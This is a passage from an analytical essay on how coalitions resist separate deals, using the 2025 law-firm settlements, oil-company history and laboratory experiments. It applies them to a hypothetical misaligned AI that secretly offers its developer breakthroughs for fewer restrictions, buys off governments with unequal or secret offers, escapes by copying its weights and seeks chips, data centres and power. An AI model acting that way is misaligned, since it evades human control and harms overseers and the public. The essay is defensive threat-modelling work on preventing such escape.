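Fear of losing in court cannot fully explain why the firms settled. A judge had temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie eight days before Paul Weiss settled. By 11 April, when five more firms signed deals, judges had also blocked most of the orders against Jenner and WilmerHale.

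Little systematic research seems to exist on the firms' reasons, so the best evidence is court findings and what the firms said at the time. The risk of losing clients was a large part of their reasoning. Jenner earned 40 per cent of its income from government contractors, and the judge in its case accepted that prospective clients might go elsewhere, according to JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025).

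Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that the firm had first prepared to sue. He had hoped other firms would support it, but some, he wrote, were instead trying to win over its clients and recruit its lawyers. He concluded that even a victory in court might not save the firm, because clients would still see it as out of favour with the government. Karp was defending an unpopular decision, so he had reason to stress how few choices he had.

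Competitors could lead a firm to settle without intending to help the government. Suppose settling costs a firm 10. If it sues, it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its clients' confidence and losing only 5, and a 20 per cent chance of a panic in which clients and partners leave for rival firms and it loses 60. Suing then costs 16 on average, so the firm settles. If the rivals could promise not to recruit from it, and this reduced the loss in a panic to 20, suing would cost 8 on average and the firm would sue.

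No large group of firms made such a promise. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did. The brief gave Perkins Coie moral support and a legal argument but did not replace any lost income.

Settling carried commercial risks too. Several well-known partners left Paul Weiss within months, and some companies moved work to firms that had sued. A firm deciding in March 2025 could foresee the risk of losing government contractors as clients more easily than these losses.

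### What the settlements bought

None of the nine firms had received a further order by the summer of 2026, but their settlements had not completely ended the pressure on them. The American Bar Association was suing the administration over its treatment of law firms, and wanted messages from Boris Epshteyn, the Trump lawyer who had negotiated the settlements. In July the Justice Department demanded related documents from all nine firms and from the four that had sued. Masnick (2026), a sharp critic of the settlements, quotes a New York Times report that some of the nine feared a new executive order if they resisted. He also mentions the legal commentator David Lat's view that the deals had not turned out so badly for the firms.

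In November 2026, Kirkland became the first of the nine firms to give Congress details of its work. It had done about $11.8 million worth of work for federal agencies, out of the $125 million it had promised. Elias, in *Big Law sold out to save itself*, reports that this took more than 6,400 hours, for agencies that included the Commerce and Defense Departments, and cites another $18.7 million of work for outside clients whose causes Trump had listed. The two amounts add up to about a quarter of what Kirkland promised.

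Kirkland declined the administration's requests for help with a planned arch in Washington and with the Kennedy Center, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). Three Democratic lawmakers called the deal coerced, while Kirkland said it had kept its discretion over what work to accept. The refusals support Kirkland's claim, but they don't show whether the firm made the deal freely.

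Other signers have disclosed much less. In August, lawmakers complained about a three-sentence reply from Skadden, as Law360's *Dems Slam Skadden's 'Nothing To See Here' Trump Deal Reply* reported. Cadwalader has since merged with Hogan Lovells, which says Cadwalader's promises do not bind the merged firm.

The deals may have harmed outsiders more than the firms that signed them. Lat found that large firms were mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies, so clients who wanted to bring such cases had fewer firms to choose from. Some firms might have avoided those cases even without the deals, so it is hard to say how much of their absence the deals caused.

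### How the cases compare

| | Oil companies, 1970 | Oil companies, 1971–73 | Law firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early targets | Occidental, which had little oil elsewhere | Occidental and Hunt, then BP | Perkins Coie, then Paul Weiss |
| Could rivals gain from a target's trouble? | Yes, because Occidental was taking their customers | Yes, but the majors also feared similar demands in the Gulf | Yes, by recruiting its clients and lawyers |
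| Help from other firms | Oil at the normal price for outside buyers | Replacement oil, promised in advance | A supporting brief, with no compensation |
| Help from courts | None | None that restored the field | Judges blocked the orders within days or weeks |
| Outcome | All the main producers accepted | BP and Hunt lost their field; others gave up control | Nine settled; four sued and won |

Libya picked the company least able to refuse. Trump seems to have chosen his first law firms for their past clients and lawyers, and some of those firms were willing to fight. But after Paul Weiss settled, firms that had received no order began to settle too. In both cases, one well-known surrender changed what the other companies expected.

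Help from other oil companies came too late for Occidental in 1970. In 1971 it was ready in time and kept Hunt going for about a year and a half. The law firms had no such help, but four of them held out successfully because each could get a court order on its own. This made their situation different from a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch the deer only by cooperating.

### Competing AI companies

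An AI looking for an AI company to sign first might do as Libya did and start with a vulnerable one, in this case a company that was short of money or computing power and falling behind. Suppose a company discovered that its most advanced model was secretly offering it research breakthroughs in return for fewer restrictions. If it refused, it might have to withdraw the model for months. Meanwhile, rivals could take its customers and staff, and one of those rivals might accept a similar offer.

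The equivalent of replacement oil would be a promise by the other companies to serve the affected company's customers at cost and hand them back afterwards. They would have to agree on this before anyone knew which company would need it. As in 1971, they would probably want assurance from competition authorities first. It would also help to include the smaller companies, which might be the easiest to tempt. The promise would need to last as long as the model might be unsafe, because a company that expected six months of help but thought the danger might last two years would still have reason to sign a separate deal.

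Such insurance compensates firms that refuse a deal but does not reduce what a firm gains by signing one. Libya and the Trump administration mostly demanded things from firms, whereas an AI could offer one company a lead over the others. The companies would also need a way to make signing less profitable, such as a bond or a duty to share whatever the AI provided. Sharing would be dangerous if what the AI provided was unsafe.

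Courts might not protect an AI company as they protected the four law firms. The firms were defending their own rights against a government that had to obey the judges, but a court could not count on a misaligned AI to obey an order to stop punishing a company. Judges may also be more cautious when an AI company challenges a government decision involving national security. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that in September 2026 a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain.

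If a company reported its model's offer, governments could still limit how much business it lost to competitors. A regulator that learned of the offer could require every company to test for similar offers and pause any model that made them. The company would then have less reason to hide the offer, provided it trusted the regulator to act before its customers left.

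## What laboratory experiments show about resisting separate offers

Several pressures were at work when Prussia left the war against France and when Paul Weiss settled with the Trump administration, and nobody can rerun either event with one pressure removed. Experimenters can come closer by paying volunteers to play games like those in earlier examples, changing a single rule, such as whether the players may talk, and seeing whether more coalitions hold.

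### A leader who takes from one person and pays another

Cason and Mui turned Weingast's account of a ruler who shares the spoils into a three-person game. If the leader leaves the other two alone, the leader gets 6 points and they get 8 each. The leader can instead take 6 points from one of them, the victim. Of those, 3 are destroyed, 2 go to the leader, and 1 goes to the other person, the beneficiary. The victim and the beneficiary then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resisting costs 1 point. If both resist, the leader gets nothing. If only one does, the leader succeeds.

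With the victim's points first in each cell, the two of them face this choice:

| | Beneficiary goes along | Beneficiary resists |
|---|---|---|
| Victim goes along | 2, 9 | 2, 8 |
| Victim resists | 1, 9 | 7, 7 |

The victim should resist if the chance that the beneficiary will also resist is more than one in six. The beneficiary always earns more by going along, so two people who care only about their own points will never resist in a single round. A beneficiary who dislikes the leader's behaviour might resist, but defeating the leader has to be worth more than 2 points to them if the victim is certain to resist, and more than 3 if the victim is only 50 per cent likely to.

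Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 students at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States, and compared the results with those of 144 students from their 2007 study. The instructions used neutral words and avoided terms like "leader" and "victim". In the 2007 sessions, players met new partners every round. In the later sessions, groups stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or for a random number of rounds, with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round, decided by rolling a die.

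Leaders could also take from both people at once, which earned them 12 if it worked. In the first ten rounds, the two victims jointly resisted 69 per cent of these attempts. Leaders soon learned to take from one person instead, and did so in more than 95 per cent of their takings after the tenth round.

Repetition should have made this harder. When a die decides, a group can expect seven more rounds after the present one. Suppose that both people resist every time as long as the other has always done so, and that the leader takes from both for good once either of them gives in. A beneficiary who resists can then expect 7 points now and 8 in each later round, or 63 in all. One who goes along gets 9 now and 2 in each later round, or 23. Yet leaders in these groups still took from somebody in 88 per cent of rounds. The figures below leave out the first 20 rounds, while players were learning:

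| How long groups lasted | Leader took, no messages | Leader took, with messages | Both resisted, no messages | Both resisted, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die ended them | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The last two columns give the share of attempts to divide the pair that met joint resistance. Without messages, repetition clearly reduced taking only in the 50-round groups. Private messages reduced it in every kind of group, and strangers who could exchange them did about as well as people who spent 50 rounds together without them. Results varied widely between sessions. Among the 50-round groups with messages, leaders chose to take in 10 per cent of rounds in one session and 94 per cent in another.

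### Punishing the one who resists

Repetition had so little effect because leaders can also learn from earlier rounds. Suppose the leader always targets the same victim unless the beneficiary resists. When the die decides, a beneficiary who goes along can expect 9 points a round for eight rounds, or 72. If the beneficiary resists alone and the leader makes them the victim for the rest of the game, they get 8 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 22. Even if resistance stopped the leader for good, the beneficiary would get only 63. So only someone who dislikes the taking would resist, and they would be risking 50 points.

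Leaders did retaliate in this way. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round groups in which the leader kept taking for most of the game. In nine of these groups, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, and the leader turned on that person in eight of the nine. In another 13, both people resisted, and the leader turned on the former beneficiary in ten. Resistance could still work, since in 30 eight-round groups the leader tried to divide the pair and later stopped, and in 26 of these the beneficiary had resisted.

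To test how much the fear of retaliation mattered, Cason and Mui ran six more sessions in which they shuffled the two people's labels every round, so the leader could see that someone had resisted but could not tell who to punish next. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 per cent of the time instead of 12.8 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Players in these sessions could not send messages, so the whole increase came from hiding who had resisted.

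Hiding a refusal from an AI would be difficult, because the AI knows whom it approached and what they answered. However, governments could keep secret from it who voted to cut off its electricity and who paid into a fund for a threatened member. A secret ballot would protect governments that fear being singled out, but it would also protect any government that had already signed a deal with the AI and was voting on its behalf.

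### Whose promise matters

In the sessions with messages, each of the two people told the other whether they intended to resist. These statements were not binding. The leader knew about the messages but could not read them.

| Who signalled resistance | How often both then resisted |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1–4% |
| Only the beneficiary | 12–33% |
| Both | 48–70% |

In nearly half of all cases, the victim signalled resistance and the beneficiary did not, and this almost never led to joint resistance. Victims always want help, so a beneficiary learns little from the victim's message. The victim learns more from the beneficiary's message, because a beneficiary who does not plan to resist gets 9 whatever the victim does, and so has no reason to mislead the victim. Victims also resisted in vain less often when messages were allowed. One person resisted without the other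 in 28 to 42 per cent of cases without messages, and in 22 to 29 per cent with them.

If governments behaved in the same way, a declaration of resistance would matter most when it came from the state that an AI had offered to reward, since the states that stood to lose would call for resistance anyway. But that state could have a motive to lie that the students lacked. A government that planned to sign might promise to refuse so that its rivals would refuse too, leaving it the only one with the AI's technology.

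The messages also worked because they were private. Cason and Mui conclude that rulers have good reason to make their subjects' communications visible, so that they can find and punish those who plan to resist. An AI that had broken into government networks, as in Shulman's scenario, could do the same before anyone acted.

### Paying buyers to sign

The leader in Cason and Mui's game pays a fixed price for the beneficiary's support. Experiments on exclusive contracts let the divider choose the price, which makes them a closer test of the three-state example.

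In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) studied one seller and two buyers. If both buyers refuse the seller's contract, a cheaper rival enters the market and each buyer gets 500 points. If either signs, the rival stays out and each buyer gets 165 points, plus whatever the seller paid that buyer to sign. The seller gets 500 points minus those payments if either buyer signs, and 50 if neither does. A buyer whose refusal would let the rival enter should therefore want more than 335 points to sign.

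The seller can afford to pay that much to one buyer but not to both, so in theory a seller who approaches them one at a time pays almost nothing, as the AI does in the three-state example.

The experimenters recruited 198 students at the University of Copenhagen, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and could not talk to each other. Each student played under only one set of rules:

| How the seller made offers | Cost in theory | How often a buyer signed | Average cost when one did |
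|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the same time | 0–450 | 53% | 286 |
| Unequal, at the same time | 0–336 | 59% | 254 |
| In turn, in public | 0–1 | 81% | 248 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 0–1 | 74% | 261 |

Being able to make unequal offers did not help sellers much by itself. The difference between 53 and 59 per cent could easily be chance. Approaching the buyers in turn did help, as the theory of exclusive contracts suggests, but sellers still had to offer the first buyer a substantial amount. First buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and sellers offered them 182 on average when offers were public.

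Boone and colleagues compare these refusals with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People often reject small shares. But first buyers also had a practical reason to refuse, because it often worked. After a first buyer refused a public offer, the second buyer signed only 51 per cent of the time. Some sellers offered the second buyer too little, and a quarter of second buyers turned down offers above 335, although accepting would have earned them more.

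For a first buyer who knew these odds, refusing meant a 49 per cent chance of saving 335 points, worth about 164 points on average. Accepting the average offer of 182 was therefore slightly better than refusing, and accepting an offer of 1 was much worse. Given how second buyers behaved, first buyers demanded roughly what a selfish person should have. In the three-state example, A signs for almost nothing because it is certain that B and C will sell. If A were as unsure of B and C as the first buyers should have been of the second buyers, an AI would have to pay A about half of what a pivotal state would want.

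Sellers who could make unequal offers at the same time earned the most when they made moderate offers to both buyers, rather than using the textbook strategy of offering one buyer a lot and the other very little. About 27 per cent of their pairs of offers gave one buyer more than 335 and the other very little, and these earned the seller 119 on average. Other pairs earned 183, and pairs in which both offers were moderate earned 208. Two moderate offers left the buyers free to refuse together, but often succeeded because neither buyer could be sure what the other would do.

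Boone and colleagues cite an experiment by Smith in which sellers had to offer every buyer the same terms. Exclusion was more likely when the seller needed fewer buyers to sign.

### Why talking helps less when offers can be unequal

The Copenhagen buyers could not talk to each other. In *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the effect of letting buyers talk in a similar game with one seller and two buyers. When the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, communication made exclusion less likely and led sellers to make more generous offers. When the seller could offer different terms, sellers responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers. Boone and colleagues note that allowing unequal offers made exclusion more likely only when buyers could talk.

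This fits the earlier argument that talking is enough only while all the members would rather refuse together. With the Copenhagen payoffs, two buyers offered 200 each would each get 365 if both signed and 500 if both refused. If they can talk, the offer will probably fail, and a seller who must treat them equally can only raise it for both.

A seller who is allowed to treat buyers differently can offer one buyer 340 and the other nothing. The favoured buyer then gets 505 by signing and 500 by keeping a promise to refuse. In Cason and Mui's experiment, beneficiaries had even more to lose by joining a victim in resisting the leader. Messages still helped them resist, but only because some beneficiaries were willing to give up points to see the leader fail.

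These results support combining an equal-terms rule with reliable communication. With equal terms alone, the Copenhagen buyers still signed in more than half of all rounds, and communication alone would have left them vulnerable to a high offer made to just one buyer. However, Landeo and Spier may have seen more divide-and-conquer offers than usual because they gave sellers only four possible payments, and sellers with few intermediate options will choose an extreme more often.

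Landeo and Spier also varied who made the offers. In some sessions a human seller chose them, and in others a computer repeated offers that human sellers had made earlier, which the buyers knew. When buyers could talk, they were more likely to sign if the offers came from a human seller. One possible reason is that buyers respond to apparent generosity, which a computer repeating old offers doesn't show. An AI that chose its own terms and explained them in friendly language might seem more like the human seller, but the experiment didn't test this because its computer didn't choose the offers.

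### Secret offers

An AI could keep its offer to each government secret from the others. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, found that this secrecy should make divide-and-conquer offers fail. The three-state example illustrates their argument. In it, the AI gains 20 from two signatures and a pivotal state wants a payment of 8 to sign.

Suppose everyone expects the AI to offer B and C 8 each and A nothing, all at the same time. If the AI secretly offers A 1 as well, A still believes that B and C have been offered 8 each and will both sign. A therefore expects the AI to be free whatever A does, and takes the 1. The AI now needs only one more signature, so it can leave C out and pay 9 instead of 16. The expected plan cannot be an equilibrium, because the AI would gain by departing from it.

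This version assumes that a surprising offer doesn't change A's beliefs about B and C. A more suspicious government would ask what such an offer implied about the AI's other offers. In a presentation of the same work, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015) show that the plan still fails. A reasons that the AI must expect a refusal of such a small sum, and must therefore be paying B and C in full. A again concludes that the AI will succeed anyway, and takes the money.

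The plan still works if A assumes that a surprising offer to itself means that B and C have received the same offer. A would then expect them to turn down 1, so A would have no reason to accept it either. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider such beliefs strong and unrealistic, because they require A to think that the AI is making offers that do not serve its own interests or is misjudging who will accept.

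Secrecy doesn't prevent a worse outcome, in which three states all sign for nothing because each expects the other two to sign. The AI has no reason to change its offers, since it is already paying nothing. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer prove that such outcomes exist whatever the recipients believe about surprising offers. Secrecy therefore rules out the strategy in which the AI pays 16, but the AI can still get the signatures for nothing, which works only if the states distrust each other.

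Secrecy can also create that distrust. For a Copenhagen buyer offered 194, the average when offers had to be equal, refusing is worthwhile only if the other buyer is more than 58 per cent likely to refuse too. Suppose the buyer thinks the other would be 80 per cent likely to refuse 194. If both can see that they have the same offer, the buyer refuses. If offers are secret and the buyer sees a 30 per cent chance that the other has received an irresistible one, the probability that the other will refuse falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent, so the buyer signs even if no irresistible offer was made.

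Experiments have not found that secrecy helps the divider much. Landeo and Spier's 2008 working paper reported that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude a rival profitably. In Copenhagen, hiding the first buyer's offer from the second lowered the rate of exclusion from 81 to 74 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the seller made both offers at once and each buyer saw only one, exclusion was about as common as with public offers. In an earlier experiment by Boone and colleagues, by contrast, offers made in turn increased exclusion only when the first was secret. But those students had already played a round of games with equal offers, and the researchers suspect that good results in those games had taught the buyers to expect more. They regard the later data as more reliable.

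An AI could also make its offers public when that helped it. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that a seller might make divide-and-conquer offers work through a binding public announcement or a clear rule about who is entitled to payment. For example, an AI might announce that it will give a cure for some disease to the first two countries that sign. In 2017, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer extended the result about secret offers to labour relations and settlement negotiations, among other settings. But the result applies most clearly to offers made at the same time. When offers are made in turn, as in the cheapest version of the three-state example, it is hard to say what a sensible recipient should believe after an unexpected offer.

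This complicates the case for making governments report every offer they receive. Reporting would reassure a government that feared others had received better terms, but it would also recreate the public conditions in which buying off some members can work. Coalitions would probably still gain from reporting, because neither an equal-terms rule nor a bond can work if nobody knows who has been offered what. Sending the reports only to other members would also keep the AI from learning who was wavering.

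### From students to governments

The sums in these experiments were small. In Copenhagen, 500 points were worth 10 Danish kroner, so the 335 points a buyer lost through exclusion came to about 90 euro cents per round. When the first buyer refused, sellers who succeeded paid the second about 346 points. By accepting, the second buyer earned only 11 points more than by refusing, or roughly 3 cents. It is easy to reject an offer on principle when so little money is at stake. A government that would have to give up a vaccine or lose a war might be much less willing, so the experiments may overstate how often the last member would stay loyal.

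Other features of the experiments probably make resistance look harder than it is. The students were anonymous, many of them changed partners constantly, and those in Cason and Mui's experiments could send only one yes-or-no message per round. Governments have embassies, treaties and years to find out what their partners intend. They can also promise each other money, which the students could not.

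The comparisons between rules are more informative than the percentages, because students under different rules played for similar sums with similar strangers. But even these comparisons often rest on few independent observations, because players in the same session influence one another. When Cason and Mui tested the effect of hiding who had resisted, they therefore treated each session as one observation, which gave them six per condition. The effect was large enough to detect with that few, but another group would need to replicate it before anyone relied on its size.

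The experiments leave out several parts of the problem. The seller in Copenhagen always paid, so buyers never had to decide whether to believe a promise. The leader in Cason and Mui's game did not become stronger after a successful round, whereas an AI might use its first deal to make the next party lose more by refusing. Each student personally bore the loss from signing, unlike a leader who expects to leave office soon.

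## How many states or firms would an AI need?

In the Copenhagen experiment the seller needed one signature out of two, and in the three-state example the AI needs two out of three. The number a real AI needed would depend on what it wanted, how many suppliers there were and how much each could provide. The fewer signers it needed, the more suppliers would have to refuse in order to block it.

### Why suppliers undercut one another

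Mohseni derives the result about interchangeable suppliers from a simple auction in which two or more identical groups of people can each supply the same input. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI buys from the group that asks for least. The others get only their disagreement points, which Mohseni assumes are worse than what they had before AI.

Suppose each group had 10 before AI and would have 4 without a deal. If the lowest bid is 7, a losing group can bid 6.5, win the sale and get 6.5 instead of 4. The groups keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 4. Even an AI willing to pay 1,000 for the input pays only 4, because any group that charged more would lose the sale.

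If the groups' disagreement points differ, the winner gets at most the second-lowest disagreement point. For example, if three groups would have 3, 4 and 6 without a deal, the winner will get about 4.

The argument assumes that one group can supply everything the AI wants. Suppose instead that the AI needs 60 units and three suppliers have 25 each. Any two of them have only 50 units together, so the AI needs all three, and each can hold out for a good price. If a fourth supplier with 25 units appears, the AI needs only three of the four, and the suppliers can start undercutting each other.

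Suppliers can also escape by controlling the input jointly. Mohseni assumes this joint control, but the suppliers would face the same kind of separate offers as the three states. They would need an equal-terms rule, a bond or some other device to stay together.

### Life outside the chokepoint

Mohseni also computes an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computing. This group has more than twice the bargaining power of the other 95 per cent combined. If bargaining failed, the small group would lose 20 per cent of what it had before AI, and everyone else would lose 80 per cent.

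The example measures how much the AI would have to care about people for each group to stay as well off as before. The scale runs from 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goal, to 1, for one that cares only about people. The exact figures depend on the units Mohseni chose, so the comparison between groups matters more than the numbers:

| What the AI could produce without people | Care the small group needs | Care everyone else needs |
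|---|---|---|
| 50% of what it produces with them | 0 | 0.81 |
| 90% of what it produces with them | 0 | 0.96 |

The small group needs the AI's goodwill only once the AI could produce more than 92 per cent as much without people. Averages can hide the difference between this group and everyone else. In the 50 per cent case, an AI at 0.75 on the scale would leave people better off on average than before AI, but 95 per cent of them would be worse off.

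The gap comes entirely from the assumption that most people would bargain from a weaker position than the small group. If everyone else had the same bargaining power and lost as little from a breakdown, they too would need no goodwill in the 50 per cent case. In Mohseni's auction, the AI could replace any of them with somebody else, which is one reason to expect them to be weaker.

Everyone else's prospects would then depend on how the small group treated them. Mohseni compares this with states that need little tax revenue from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

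The small group could promise to share its gains, but others might not believe it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival if it got such AI first. The main difficulties they see are that the gains from breaking the promise could far exceed any penalty that looks large today, and that American leaders or their intentions could change once the country had overwhelming power. They are more hopeful if other countries doubt that such dominance is possible, because a small increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war.

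Outsiders who distrust the small group have a reason to deal with the AI. Suppose a country expects a payoff of 8 if the states at the chokepoint keep their promise to share and 1 if they break it, and the AI offers it a deal worth 5. The country should refuse only if it thinks the promise is more than 57 per cent likely to hold. A narrow coalition is easier to keep together, but it leaves more countries facing this choice. Their choice matters to the coalition if any of them has something the AI could use in place of what the coalition controls.

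### Chips and the machines that make them

The supply of AI chips is most concentrated in the machines that print them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced processors. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers.

American export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's computing capacity, thinks China probably won't have its own equivalent until after 2030. Until then, Chinese factories have to use an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and the most advanced chips take longer and cost more to produce with it.

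ASML also sells DUV machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that an American proposal to further restrict its DUV sales to China would speed up China's work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Dassen had a commercial reason to say so, since ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Still, countries that use a chokepoint against others give them a reason to find a way around it.

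The most important buyer of EUV machines is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, estimates that TSMC had 75 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung of South Korea had 6.4 per cent, and China's SMIC came third. These figures cover simple chips as well as advanced ones.

Intel and Samsung are possible substitutes for TSMC. Both began selling chips made with the newest process, 2-nanometre, in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Intel's chip was for laptops and Samsung's was for phones, and advanced factories were already struggling to meet demand, so neither company could quickly take over TSMC's AI orders. The best AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South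 Korea and Micron in the United States.

China has a separate but much smaller supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's output for the year will equal about 23 million H100s. Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese-made fast memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

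An AI that wanted large numbers of the best new chips would therefore need deals with at least a chip factory and a memory maker, and with ASML if the factory had to expand. The Chinese government could offer it a whole supply chain in a single deal, but the output would be only about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

### The owners of existing computers

An AI might not need any new chips, because it could rent or take over those already in use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to roughly 5 million H100s, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies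 rent abroad.

These estimates imply a world total of about 20 million H100s, so the number of signers an AI needs depends heavily on its size:

| Computing power the AI needs | Share of the world total | Fewest owners who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 0.5% | One of many companies |
| 1 million H100s | 5% | One of the largest American owners, or nearly all Chinese companies together |
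| 10 million H100s | 50% | At least three of the largest American owners |

If the AI's needs stay the same, the share of the world's AI computing power it needs will fall as the total grows. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about as large as the world's whole stock at the end of 2025. An AI that needed a million H100s would then need only 2 or 3 per cent of the total, and more companies could each supply it on their own.

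Large data centres are easier to count than their owners. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three biggest in November 2026 as Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 megawatts), SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans for a site in Wisconsin to have more than twice New Carlisle's present capacity by 2028.

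Colossus 2 is the largest by computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent as much, although it is probably one of the largest in China. Horinger's estimated computing power is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. The site could host a small AI but would be a poor substitute for Colossus 2.

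An AI might want more hosts than it needs, in case one turned against it. If each host had a 20 per cent chance of shutting it down in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that three hosts would all do so would be 0.8 per cent. A coalition would therefore gain something by limiting the AI to one host, even if that host gave it enough computers to run on.

### Electricity and AI companies

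Electricity is the easiest of these inputs to replace. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dozens of countries could power a site the size of New Carlisle, which needs only about a three-thousandth of the world's electricity. But an AI cannot easily move a building full of chips to another country, so the local power company can shut down a site unless it has its own generators.

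*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Cheap electricity can partly make up for inefficient chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger needs three or four times as much power capacity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. But electricity cannot replace missing chips, so a country with plenty of electricity and few chips would be a useful partner for an AI only if somebody else supplied the chips.

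Five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, have the most computing power for developing AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Although they compete for customers, a misaligned AI could not substitute one for another, because it needs the company that holds its weights to release them. It no longer needs that company once it has copied itself elsewhere or the company has published the weights.

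Some of these companies would need a second firm's cooperation to honour a deal with their own AI. OpenAI rents most of its computers from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A cloud company that learned of the deal could cut off the developer. Google DeepMind and Meta mostly use their parent companies' computers, so no outside firm could cut them off. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably lies outside the leading developers, so an AI that had escaped would have many other places to look for it.

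### Surviving and growing

An AI would need far fewer partners to keep running than to grow:

| Input | Signers needed to keep running | Signers needed to grow much larger |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | One, the company that holds its weights, or none after it escapes | None, if it can do its own research |
| Data centres | One owner | Several of the largest owners |
| Electricity | One local supplier | Several, from a wide choice of countries |
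| Advanced chips | None until its present chips wear out | TSMC or a rival, and a memory maker; or China, for far fewer chips |
| Chip-making machines | None | ASML, if factories must expand beyond the machines they have |

To stop an escaped AI from running at all, a coalition would have to include almost everyone who owns a large data centre, and one defector would be enough to make it fail. A coalition that only tried to stop the AI from growing would be much smaller. The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could largely prevent that growth, provided China also refused to supply the AI. ASML's refusal to sell machines would take years to have its full effect, because TSMC could keep using the ones it already had.

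An AI would need fewer states or firms as it came to depend less on people. If it learned to run on a tenth of the computers, it would need only one owner instead of several. If robots could mine the materials, build the factories and repair the power stations, even TSMC and ASML would lose their leverage over it. Mohseni lists robots that can run the whole computing supply chain among the developments that would end AI's dependence on people.

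People could lose out well before that. Mohseni traces a hypothetical path on which the AI becomes more independent and a tougher bargainer at the same time. If the AI doesn't care about people, trade can still leave both sides better off than they would be without each other until the AI can produce two thirds as much without people. But people fall below their pre-AI level when it can produce only about a third as much, because by then it can insist on most of the gains. Although the path is an illustration, not a forecast, it supports Mohseni's advice to track how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as how capable AI is.

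### What companies and governments have promised

By December 2026, leading AI companies had endorsed slowing down but had made no binding agreement to do it together. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would give a company time to discover an offer from the new model, but the company would still have to decide how to respond.

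Companies have made their arrangements with outside evaluators separately. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements covering METR and three other organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

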